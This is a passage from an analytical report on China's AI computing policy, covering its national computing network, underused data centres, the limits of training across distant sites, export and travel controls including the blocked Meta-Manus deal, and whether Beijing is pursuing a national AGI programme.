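A quick grid connection may be worth more than any of these, because chips lose value while they sit without power. Some inland projects take electricity directly from a nearby solar farm and buy wind power under long-term contracts. In June 2026, the NDRC and the energy regulator issued an energy plan that calls for officials to coordinate energy allocation with the siting of computing facilities, National Business Daily (2026) reports. The NDRC has admitted that planning and pricing are still obstacles, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026).

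There is no well-documented case of these levers making one of the four companies abandon one site for another. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, but does not name them. The best examples with named companies are still Tencent and Alibaba Cloud in Guizhou and ByteDance in Ulanqab, where the state made the location more attractive and the companies chose it. Officials have had a clearer effect on which chips are used, requiring Chinese chips at state-funded sites and reportedly banning Nvidia chips from ByteDance's new data centres.

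### What the service platform can do

Once a data centre is running, officials would like to know how busy it is and send customers to its spare machines. Xinhua describes a national computing service platform that is connecting the platforms of 31 provinces and regions. It has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. MIIT's blueprint, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, sets out how a system of this kind works, with one national node above regional and industry nodes:

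1. A supplier registers its computing, receives an identification code and files it with the national node.
2. The supplier connects its machines through a standard interface.
3. A customer submits a request.
4. The node searches the listed machines and network routes for a match, and registered resellers can distribute the work.
5. The node reports data on use and transactions to the national node.

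Under the published procedure, the node works like a marketplace with a monitoring system, since it can direct users only to processors that companies list for hire. Suppose Alibaba has 60,000 processors in a region, lists 5,000 and uses the rest to train Qwen. The node can direct a university to the 5,000, but the procedure gives it no way to put the university's work on the other 55,000 or to order Alibaba to list them.

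MIIT's action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, describes its approach as market-led and government-promoted. It aims to connect the "public" computing of China's leading suppliers by the end of 2026 and most public computing in the country by 2028. "Public" seems to mean computing that outsiders can rent, which would include much of Alibaba's cloud but exclude machines that a company reserves for its own models.

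Joining brings obligations. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau invited suppliers to put computing into the city's scheduling system. Applicants had to promise to connect, report data and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year. Applying was voluntary, but a local government could easily make participation a condition of land or power, and a company that needed a site quickly might well agree. That would be a stronger form of steering, though it would still fall short of taking machines away from Alibaba's Qwen models.

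Some officials have described something closer to central control. Chen Yili, an engineer at a think tank under MIIT, told a conference in 2025 that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" to be organised and scheduled. Chen's slides referred to linking public computing by 2028, so "everything" was probably an exaggeration.

The monitoring data may be more useful to the state than the marketplace is. A separate monitoring platform covered about 70% of China's AI computing in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). By September, People's Daily (2026) put the share at just over 60%. The fall need not mean that anyone disconnected, because 70% of the computing China had in March is 60% of what it had in June. Companies were installing machines faster than officials were connecting them. A government that wanted to requisition computing would need an inventory like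 this, but knowing that a company has 55,000 busy processors doesn't determine who may use them.

### Idle machines during a shortage

Tencent and Alibaba complain that they cannot get enough chips, while many state-backed data centres stand partly empty. Estimates of how empty vary a great deal:

| Date | Machines covered | Share in use | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Centres backed by local governments | 20–30% | Four unnamed Reuters sources |
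| June 2026 | AI data centres nationwide | Under 60% | Xia Lixue, co-founder of the computing company Infinigence |
| June 2026 | Processors that an ordinary customer rents for one purpose | Rarely above 20% | Fang Lei, chairman of a computing-rental company |
| July 2026 | Network around the state computing centre in Zhengzhou | From under 50% to full | An executive of the operator |

The two June figures come from China Securities Journal (2026). Xia and Fang both sell ways to use processors more efficiently, so they benefit from making waste look common, and the Zhengzhou operator has the opposite incentive. The figures also measure different things, since a customer can rent a processor for a month, which makes the data centre look full, but run it for only three days.

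If China used its idle machines more and average use rose from 60% to 80%, it would gain, on paper, the equivalent of about 440 EFLOPS without buying a chip. That is roughly the peak output of 440,000 Nvidia H200s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, and about as many H200s as Chinese companies asked Beijing for permission to buy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China links the network to this kind of gain. She thinks American export controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has.

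In practice the gain would be much smaller. Local governments often built data centres before they had customers, and the spare capacity is in small batches of different chips in distant places. It may suit a weather-forecasting company or a university laboratory, but Tencent wants large numbers of matching processors near its data, which few of the half-empty centres can offer.

### Why distant data centres don't make one cluster

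The government compares computing to electricity, and the comparison works for small jobs, since a person asking a chatbot a question won't notice if the answer comes from Gansu. The NDRC says the delay between any two hubs is now at most 20 milliseconds, although a project manager told Reuters in 2025 that many western sites had missed that standard. 景春梅, 张建红 and 李泓锟, who work at state-linked research and consulting bodies, warn that China can't simply model its computing network on its power grid, partly because computing has no settled common standards. Work done by Huawei and Nvidia chips, for example, is not interchangeable like electricity from different power stations.

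Training one large model across several sites is harder still. Engineers can put a full copy of the model at each site, give each copy different data and combine the results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would send 200 gigabytes, which would take four seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits a second. If the calculations in each step take ten seconds, the exchange could add 40% to the training time, unless engineers can overlap it with the calculations.

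More bandwidth solves much of this, and it has become cheap. Fang says a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing cost over a million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000 to 300,000. Forty such lines would cut the four seconds to 0.4 and cost at most 12 million yuan a year, less than 1% of the price of 10,000 H200s.

Delay is a bigger problem when a model is too large for each small group of chips to hold a copy. Engineers then split the model itself, and the chips may have to wait for one another a thousand times in a single step. These waits are tiny inside a building, but at 20 milliseconds each between distant sites, a thousand would add 20 seconds. Extra cables don't shorten the delay, because light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through glass fibre. Engineers therefore keep this traffic within one site and send only the combined results over long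 distances. They can also let each site work alone for many steps before exchanging anything, though this may make the model worse.

Long-distance training is still possible. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it owned the network, wrote the software and used its own chips throughout. Huawei claimed at a trade show that its optical equipment keeps more than 98% of computing efficiency over distance, but that figure does not establish how well the equipment would work with thousands of chips from rival makers.

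Chinese data centres use more than ten kinds of AI chip, according to Xia, with different programming tools and ways of communicating. In a cluster with 5,000 fast chips and 5,000 that run at 60% of their speed, giving every chip the same amount of work would leave the fast ones waiting 40% of the time and lose a quarter of the cluster's potential output. Software can give the slower chips less work, but engineers have to write and test it for each combination of chips. A government list of research challenges, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, includes managing mixed chips across regions as a task for 2026, which suggests that officials consider the problem unsolved.

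Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that scheduling mixed clusters was especially difficult and that the network was far more complicated than outsiders imagined. He added that computing may be in the north while the data is in the south. Tong supports the network in principle, but his priority is to make better use of Tencent's machines. Fang is more hopeful, arguing that because Chinese companies struggle to build very large single clusters from domestic chips, they should link many smaller ones and let customers decide how to combine them.

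Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen, expects that for the next five years the network will coordinate work within companies or between companies that choose to cooperate. It could take one or two decades before work can move freely among many suppliers, he said in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). A government that wanted a very large training run before then would probably do better to take over one company's biggest campus than to wait for the network.

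## Limits on selling AI firms abroad and on staff travel

A national computing network can schedule only the machines that companies list on it. Beijing has acted more forcefully to stop AI companies, their engineers and their technology from leaving the country. Most of these steps date from 2026, and several are still proposals or rest on anonymous accounts:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
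| From early in the year | Travel approval for some AI specialists, later for some families | Reported by anonymous sources |
| 27 April | Order to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus | Adopted |
| 1 July | Wider powers over overseas deals involving Chinese technology | Adopted |
| July | Limits on foreign access to the most advanced models | Discussed with companies |
| July | Closer scrutiny of investors in AI start-ups | Discussed with companies |
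| 15 September | Exit bans for some breaches of technology-export rules | Adopted |
| 16 October | Registration before exporting certain AI technologies | Adopted as a temporary measure |
| 16 October | Lasting export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft |

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Its Chinese founders set up its developer, Butterfly Effect, in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and launched the agent in March 2025. Two months later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. The start-up then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved its parent company to Singapore, which let it avoid Washington's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment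 Rules* (2026). American rules therefore seem to have influenced the move at least as much as Chinese ones.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, which paid more than $2 billion for it. China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On 27 April the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the announcement as a one-line statement that did not name Meta.

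The office applied foreign investment rules that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, thinks in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI industry. The case was also unusual for a review of investment in China. Chambers, a legal publisher, points out that the buyer was a Delaware company, the public seller was a Singapore company and the deal took place outside China.

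The office prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project" without naming a company. That wording may have been deliberate, because a project can include engineers, code and data that came from China, wherever the parent is registered. The office gave no reasons. Officials may find this useful, because it leaves other start-ups that have moved abroad unsure whether the office objected to where the founders came from, where they wrote the software or what they had left behind in China.

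*China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government was also investigating whether Manus and other relocated start-ups had broken export-control law. On that reading of the law, moving know-how from Beijing to Singapore could be an offence even without a sale of the company.

Meta maintained that the purchase was legal, but it complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to phase the product out, while Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). A Chinese agency can't easily enforce an order in California or Singapore, but Meta had other reasons to obey, since Chinese exporters buy a lot of advertising on its apps.

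On 11 August Manus said it would return to operating independently. It gave affected users until 23 August to back up their work before it deleted data they had generated since the sale, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It is unclear who owns Manus now. The NDRC's notice, as reported in CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026), required the parties to cancel the transaction but did not require Manus to move back to China. Beijing prevented American ownership of the company, but it has not obviously regained control of it.

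### Travel by researchers and executives

Chinese officials have long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that they had also begun requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. In late September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that relayed the report, the wider restrictions also covered well-known start-up founders, and officials planned to add more people over time.

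Nearly all of this comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Later articles mostly repeat that reporting, so they add little confirmation. Newtalk refers only to government departments, so it is unclear which agency grants approval, and no reliable figures show how many people need it or how often officials refuse. Bloomberg said that this was not a blanket ban and that the rules for families might not apply to everyone on the list. Still, ignoring an instruction to ask permission is risky, because border officers can stop a traveller at the airport.

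The published law is narrower than the reported approval system. Under State Council rules that took effect on 15 September, officials can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) called the restrictions sweeping, and Newtalk presents them as the legal basis for the later tightening. But an Alibaba researcher planning a family trip to Japan has not broken an export rule, and some people reportedly need permission for that sort of trip. Officials presumably rely on their informal authority over the companies in most cases and can use the new rules against someone who defies them.

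### Foreign access to Chinese models

In July, Reuters reported that regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. The discussions covered proprietary and open-weight models, the latter of which anyone can download and run. A month earlier, Washington had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Tan reports that Beijing was watching closely.

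The commerce and science ministries proposed much milder limits in October. Their draft, published by the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026), would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited group includes models trained on the country's most sensitive data and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Some chip designs are in the restricted group, for which exporters need a licence.

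Suppose one of Alibaba's Qwen models were in the restricted group. Using the ministry's explanation in Xinhua, the draft would treat Alibaba's foreign business as follows:

| What Alibaba does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a connection for other software | Not an export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
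| Releases the model as open source | Export with simplified licensing |

Foreigners could therefore keep using the model, but Alibaba would need permission to hand it over to most foreign customers. The draft leaves out the broad limits on access that officials had discussed in July, possibly because companies objected. Lawyers who took part in the consultations said the draft had changed to reflect companies' concerns, according to a commentary by the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian on 凤凰网. The account has an interest in making the controls look reasonable, but the exemptions appear in the ministry's own explanation.

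The ministries invited public comments on the draft until 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters the ministries could finish it before 2027, though the official notice gives no completion date.

Under the registration requirement, which is already in force, a company must file details before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or lets a foreign owner take control of the business that holds it. The filing names the buyer, destination, intended use and expected price. Yuyuan Tantian says DeepSeek and the Shanghai AI company MiniMax both registered, then released their models and licensed them abroad, so the requirement does not seem to have obstructed ordinary business. It would matter more in another case like Manus, because officials would have the details before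 the sale closed and could act without having to separate the two companies later.

### Foreign investors

Tan reports that the regulations of 1 July gave officials broad powers to undo completed deals and examine investments that might harm China's strategic interests. They also invited organisations and individuals to report attempts to evade export controls through third countries. There is less evidence of restrictions aimed specifically at AI investors. Officials raised the idea with companies that month, and Bloomberg later reported that Beijing had taken steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. The site gave no details.

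China's securities regulator is changing how start-ups sell shares. Many have used an offshore parent company, often registered in the Cayman Islands, which foreign funds can easily buy into and sell. Withers, a law firm, describes a push for companies to list their mainland entities directly in Hong Kong instead. Foreigners can still buy the shares, but the company remains under Chinese company law and is harder to sell quietly to a buyer such as Meta. In the long run, this may keep more AI companies under Chinese ownership than occasionally banning an acquisition would.

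These limits have not cut the large companies off from foreign money. Alibaba's August share sale and ByteDance's loan, partly from foreign banks, both came after the Manus order. Those investors and lenders earn a return but do not control the company, so they pose much less of a problem for Beijing than a foreign buyer does.

### The effect on capital spending

These limits keep firms and staff in China that make capital spending more productive. Suppose Alibaba has bought 10 billion yuan of servers for Qwen, and ten of its best researchers want to join an American laboratory. If officials refuse them permission to leave, Alibaba will probably train better models on those servers than it would have without them. But management still controls the budget, and can rent the servers to customers, use them for shopping recommendations, or cancel the next order and spend the money on meal delivery.

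The order cancelling Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus also did not move that money into Chinese data centres. Most of it would have gone to the start-up's owners. The price was about 2% of what Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu will probably spend on capital projects in 2026.

The October draft could have a more direct effect on overseas spending. The ministry offers Chinese companies simplified licensing for computing centres that they build and operate themselves abroad. Taken literally, this wording favours owning a site in Malaysia over renting one, which would turn some rent into capex. But the ministry also mentioned a company's own overseas cloud, which might include its own servers in a rented building. The difference matters to ByteDance, which leases much of its foreign capacity. Travel approval could also delay foreign projects that need specialists from Beijing, but the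 US licensing rule is a much larger obstacle.

### Earlier departures and scarcer foreign money

Founders and researchers can avoid these restrictions by leaving China before they apply. Manus already had a successful product, two Chinese offices and staff to dismiss when it moved. A founder who has seen what happened to Manus might register and hire in Singapore from the start. A young researcher might take a job in California before becoming important enough to be put on an official list. Bloomberg expects the travel rules to make ambitious specialists decide early in their careers whether to leave. If Bloomberg is right, Beijing will keep today's leading engineers but lose some of the next group. That loss will be hard to measure because there is no count of the companies that founders would otherwise have started in China.

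Foreign funding may also become scarcer, since venture investors back start-ups partly in the hope of selling them. Suppose a fund estimates that a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of being sold for $2 billion. The expected value of that sale is $200 million, before discounting for the time it takes. If half the likely buyers are American and Beijing would block any sale to them, the expected value falls to $100 million unless another buyer replaces them, and the fund will offer the founders less. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, reports that the September exit rules have also unsettled investors.

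Chinese AI start-ups that can't sell to foreign companies may well find money elsewhere. Z.AI's Hong Kong listing in January 2026 valued it at more than $6 billion, about three times what Meta paid for Manus, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can also buy start-ups, and they will pay less if American companies can't bid against them. Foreign investors had left much of the Chinese venture market by 2023, well before the Manus order, so there was less foreign money for the order to deter.

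These limits will therefore mainly hurt start-ups and their early backers. But if enough founders leave, the large companies will have fewer start-ups to buy, recruit from or rent computing power to.

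## Whether Beijing is seeking a national AGI effort

In March 2026 the Chinese government made exploring AGI part of its five-year plan, but it didn't set a budget or deadline for this or put an institution in charge. Most of its numerical targets for AI measure how widely people and companies use it. Officials could block a chip order or keep a researcher in the country to pursue either AGI or wider use of AI, so their power over the companies doesn't show what they want the companies to build.

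### General-purpose AI in official plans and speeches

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI that handles many kinds of task. It doesn't necessarily imply what Americans mean by AGI, as the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, points out. National leaders have used the term sparingly:

| Date | Plan or speech | Wording on general-purpose AI | Target or money |
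|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Research on "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | None for this research |
| August 2025 | AI Plus plan | None | Adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Xi to party leaders | None reported | None reported |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Exploring pathways towards general AI" | None for AGI |
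| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | None among his proposals | 5,000 training places for developing countries |

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the same Chinese characters appear in the 2017 plan. The phrase is ambiguous there because "general" may describe the mathematical models rather than the intelligence.

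The AI Plus plan, from China's cabinet, aims to put AI to use in six areas, including science, industry and government. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described its goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets a narrower local target of over 90% adoption for products such as new AI devices and agents. Phones with built-in assistants could presumably account for much of that adoption.

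The five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, by VandeHei's count. In EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, the AGI phrase takes up half a sentence, after multimodal models, agents, robots and swarms. The Chinese text, National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), also promises a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but lists it under brain science. The government will also study whether to build ultra-large computing clusters. That line has drawn less notice but may matter more for AGI, because a very large training run would need such clusters. The plan doesn't specify how large they would be or who would use them.

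Xi told party leaders in January that China was on the cusp of an "epoch-making" technological revolution, and that AI must not "spiral out of control", The Star reported. His speech to scientists on 8 July focused on self-reliance and on making China a leading scientific country by 2035, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). On 17 July, he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for open-source AI, wider use in industry and permanent human control (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

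Arcesati noted in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. Xi evidently expects AI to become powerful. But he was addressing foreign guests about cooperation and was unlikely to announce a race to AGI there, so his silence about one is weak evidence that China isn't in one. The half-sentence in the five-year plan is more informative because the plan is a directive to Chinese officials.

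### The case that AGI is already central

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Johnson (2025) argues that Chinese policy has moved steadily towards AGI, and that people who see it as purely practical have missed this. In Johnson's account, the 2017 plan made generalisable intelligence a research goal, local governments turned it into programmes from 2020, and national leaders tied it to economic modernisation in 2025. Johnson thinks Beijing sees advanced research and everyday use as two parts of one strategy, in which research gives China models it controls and use brings growth and public support.

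The best institutional evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to BIGAI's brochure, Zhu started special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 the institute and Peking University created a state key laboratory for general AI, and the education ministry backed a programme to train researchers. In 2024 BIGAI introduced Tong Tong, a virtual little girl that it called the world's first general intelligent agent.

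Other local governments joined in. In May 2023 the city of Beijing promised to look for new paths to AGI, fund research on large models and manage computing across several clouds. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held general-AI competitions that December. Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025 that covered robots, science, spatial reasoning, groups of agents and brain-inspired systems.

These programmes show that Chinese officials accept AGI as a goal and that some of them pay for work on it, but not that it is a central goal. The competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications of general AI, and Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that set up in the province, which is ordinary local industrial policy. BIGAI is a more serious effort, but its work on agents with basic human abilities is very different from the work on large language models that Alibaba and ByteDance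 fund. A government could give BIGAI long-term support without needing those companies' servers.

### The "new national system"

Johnson's broader argument concerns the "new national system" (新型举国体制), the party's term for concentrating state, corporate and research resources on chosen technologies. In AI, Johnson writes, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to scale up breakthroughs. This fairly describes much of Chinese policy, but the arrangement leaves the companies free to decide which breakthroughs to pursue.

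The five-year plan promises to improve the system and reserves "extraordinary measures" for a short list of technologies that includes chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on the list. AI appears in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, and the first AI task is to develop better chips and software to run on them.

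Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang made a similar distinction in July. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026) reports that he wanted to use the system for breakthroughs in core technologies and spoke of AI mainly as a way to speed up scientific research.

The system doesn't always require companies to merge their efforts. One method in the plan is to publish a problem and let teams bid to solve it. Another, which officials call "horse racing", funds several teams at once and compares their results. If the science ministry wanted a model that could do original mathematics, it could pay Alibaba and Tencent to try to build one separately.

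Other provisions would suit a joint programme better. Ministries can bring a company's own research project into a national programme and give that company more say over the technical approach, the partners and the division of funds. They also want a special mechanism for assigning people to major tasks. Officials could use both provisions for AGI, but the plan contains no instruction to do so.

### The case that adoption comes first

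Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He thinks China is competing in several races at once. Its companies try to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and build AI into robots, cars and other machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes this to both government policy and limits on what the industry can obtain.

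If policy is the stronger of those causes, Chinese companies would keep their present priorities even with unlimited chips, but if scarcity is stronger, they might put far more into training as soon as they could. The techniques Chan describes are what we would expect from companies short of chips. Many Chinese models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each word, or store numbers with less precision, and both reduce the computing required. But a company determined to reach AGI with too few chips would use the same techniques, so efficient models are weak evidence of a company's ultimate aim.

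Targets and funding are more revealing, and they mostly favor practical uses of AI. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in American Affairs, reports that besides the adoption targets, the industry ministry wants 1,000 AI agents for industry and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, pays a company 1 million yuan for releasing an open-source model but 5 million for a product that manufacturers can use. Chongqing wants its AI industry to reach 250 billion yuan. Local officials' promotion depends partly on measurable results, so they have good reason to focus on devices and sales rather than wait for AGI.

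The central government's direct funds are small compared with the companies' budgets. The national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba pledged in 2025 to spend over three years. A separate $138 billion venture fund has robots and other "embodied AI" as one of its main targets, according to Chan. That spending is hard to classify as either adoption policy or AGI research, because some Chinese researchers believe a machine must learn from the physical world to reach general intelligence.

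Other readers of the five-year plan mostly agree with Chan about its emphasis. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that Beijing was prioritising practical uses rather than focusing only on the most advanced research. China Electronics News (2026), a Chinese trade newspaper, described AI Plus as led by applications and admitted that China was short of computing and still catching up in some technologies.

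But Chan's denial is too strong. A month before the testimony, the government adopted a plan that included exploring AGI, and officials do fund advanced research. In July an NDRC official's list of priorities put stronger work on models, computing and data ahead of new applications, China.com.cn reported. American Affairs suggests that the central government has not yet chosen a single path and is letting several develop. That explanation fits the evidence better than a hidden plan for AGI or indifference to it.

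### What the companies' leaders want

Some company leaders are much more direct about AGI than officials are. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The five-year plan mentioned AGI about six months later. The chief executives of Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) have said their mission is to reach AGI by building larger language models. DeepSeek also talks about AGI.

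ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, measures the company against OpenAI and Anthropic, so its ambitions are presumably similar. Tencent's executives have talked to investors mainly about assistants, advertising and cloud customers, and Baidu's about returns. The four companies are therefore not equally interested in AGI, and a national programme would probably suit Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, better than Baidu's finance chief.

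Johnson cites Wu's remarks as evidence that the party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. The remarks are much better evidence of what Wu thinks, or of what he wants customers to think. Alibaba rents out computing power, and customers who expect AGI soon have a reason to rent more. Johnson also cites Shanda, an investment company that recruited a Tsinghua professor for an AGI venture, as an example of private investors following party priorities. But Shanda wanted to compete with DeepSeek, whose success gave investors a good reason to try the same thing without prompting from the party.

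Companies' own ambitions may make a national effort less likely. Alibaba is paying for large training runs with its shareholders' money, while ByteDance and several start-ups compete with it. If one of them builds a much better model, the government can regulate it, buy access to it and restrict its export. It doesn't have to pick the winner or pay for the losers. Officials might reconsider a national effort if the companies ran out of money or cut research to raise profits, but in 2026 Alibaba and Tencent were still increasing their spending.

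### How much the official wording can prove

Johnson treats "new-generation AI", a phrase Chinese officials use constantly, as including general intelligence because the 2017 plan defined it broadly. On that reading, Xi endorses AGI whenever he uses the standard phrase for AI. Johnson similarly reads the AI Plus plan's passages on agents and large models as a commitment to "applied AGI", although the plan doesn't use the term. Almost any ambitious AI policy would seem to pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that Beijing is seeking AGI.

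Johnson is also inconsistent about the 2017 plan, first quoting its phrase for general AI and later writing that policy in 2017–18 did not use the term.

The verbs in the five-year plan are a better guide to Beijing's intentions. The government will "fully implement" AI Plus and seek "decisive" breakthroughs in chips, but it will only "explore" paths to AGI. Drafters choose such words with some care because ministries and provinces have to turn them into budgets and targets. "Explore" normally leaves officials free to run small trials without obliging them to produce a result.

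A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that "general-purpose AI" is a better translation of the Chinese term. The original poster thought AGI was the right translation, but took the passage's brevity as a sign that officials didn't understand how important AGI would be. Officials may understand its importance and still prefer a cautious phrase, because nobody knows which research will lead to AGI. The brevity does count against the idea that the plan sets up a large programme, since ministries would need to know their part in it.

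Leaders can also change their aims before they publish a new plan. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, sees official interest in AI risk rising as Chinese models approach the best American ones. Fear of losing control could make Beijing more cautious about AGI. It could equally persuade leaders that AGI is too dangerous to leave to private companies, which would be a much stronger motive for a national programme than anything in the five-year plan.

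### Whether adoption takes chips away from research

Adoption and advanced research can support each other, as Johnson argues, but they also need some of the same chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 processors, of which 20,000 are good enough to train a large model. If its users need 70,000 processors, the 80,000 weaker ones can serve them all, and researchers can keep the rest for training. If demand grows to 100,000, managers must either turn users away or use the training chips to serve them.

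Chinese companies were close to that second position in 2026, when Tencent was short of chips for training but still allocated more processors to cloud customers. This conflict between training and cloud sales may ease over several years, because customers' payments can finance more chips and Tencent expects to reuse its new machines for training. Johnson's argument is therefore stronger for 2030 than for 2026.

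Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is the best test of its priorities, because officials had to choose between supporting AI training and protecting domestic chipmakers. A government that put AGI first would probably have let the chips in quickly once Washington was willing to license them. Chinese officials instead favored the chipmakers. When they relented, they let ByteDance and Tencent use the first 20,000 or so chips separately rather than pooling them for a single national training run.

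This is difficult to reconcile with a race to reach AGI in the next few years, but it doesn't rule out a long-term plan. Leaders who expect AGI in the late 2030s might reasonably accept weaker models now to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

### Whether a programme could be secret

Beijing might have good reasons to hide a national AGI effort. If Washington learned of one, it would probably tighten export controls further, and foreign suppliers might withdraw. If so, the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that such an effort exists than it seems.

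A larger project is harder to keep secret. A cluster of 100,000 Huawei Ascend 950PR processors would take about 13% of the 750,000 that Huawei was expected to make in 2026, according to Chan's figures, at a time when other customers were short of chips. It would also need a large site with a lot of power and cooling. Outsiders would probably notice such a data centre but not know that it belonged to a national programme. Epoch AI, for example, could measure the VNET campus in Ulanqab but couldn't be certain who used its chips.

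China's effort to make its own advanced chips gives some idea of what might leak about a secret AGI effort. Chan compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and the government names chips in its plans. Reuters also reported on a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, technology that Washington and its allies had tried to keep from China. Journalists may have missed other laboratories.

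A small research programme would be much easier to hide. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 chips, and a state laboratory could test new ideas on a cluster of that size without attracting much attention. Such a laboratory might make an important discovery, but it wouldn't need to draw on the four companies' capital spending. A programme that took tens of thousands of processors from Alibaba and Tencent would involve many more engineers, suppliers and accountants, as well as customers who could no longer rent computing power. Travel restrictions on AI researchers would help keep such a programme secret, but Beijing has other reasons for them.

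The ultra-large clusters in the five-year plan are a likely place for signs of a national AGI programme to appear. Renting a government-built cluster to several companies would add to the supply of computing, but if the government reserves one for a single model and tells rival companies to send their researchers, it will have gone well beyond exploring such a programme.

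## What a pooled national effort could command

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The companies start by sharing information. Over the next year their best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and share algorithms, data and computing power. The government builds a secure zone for them beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

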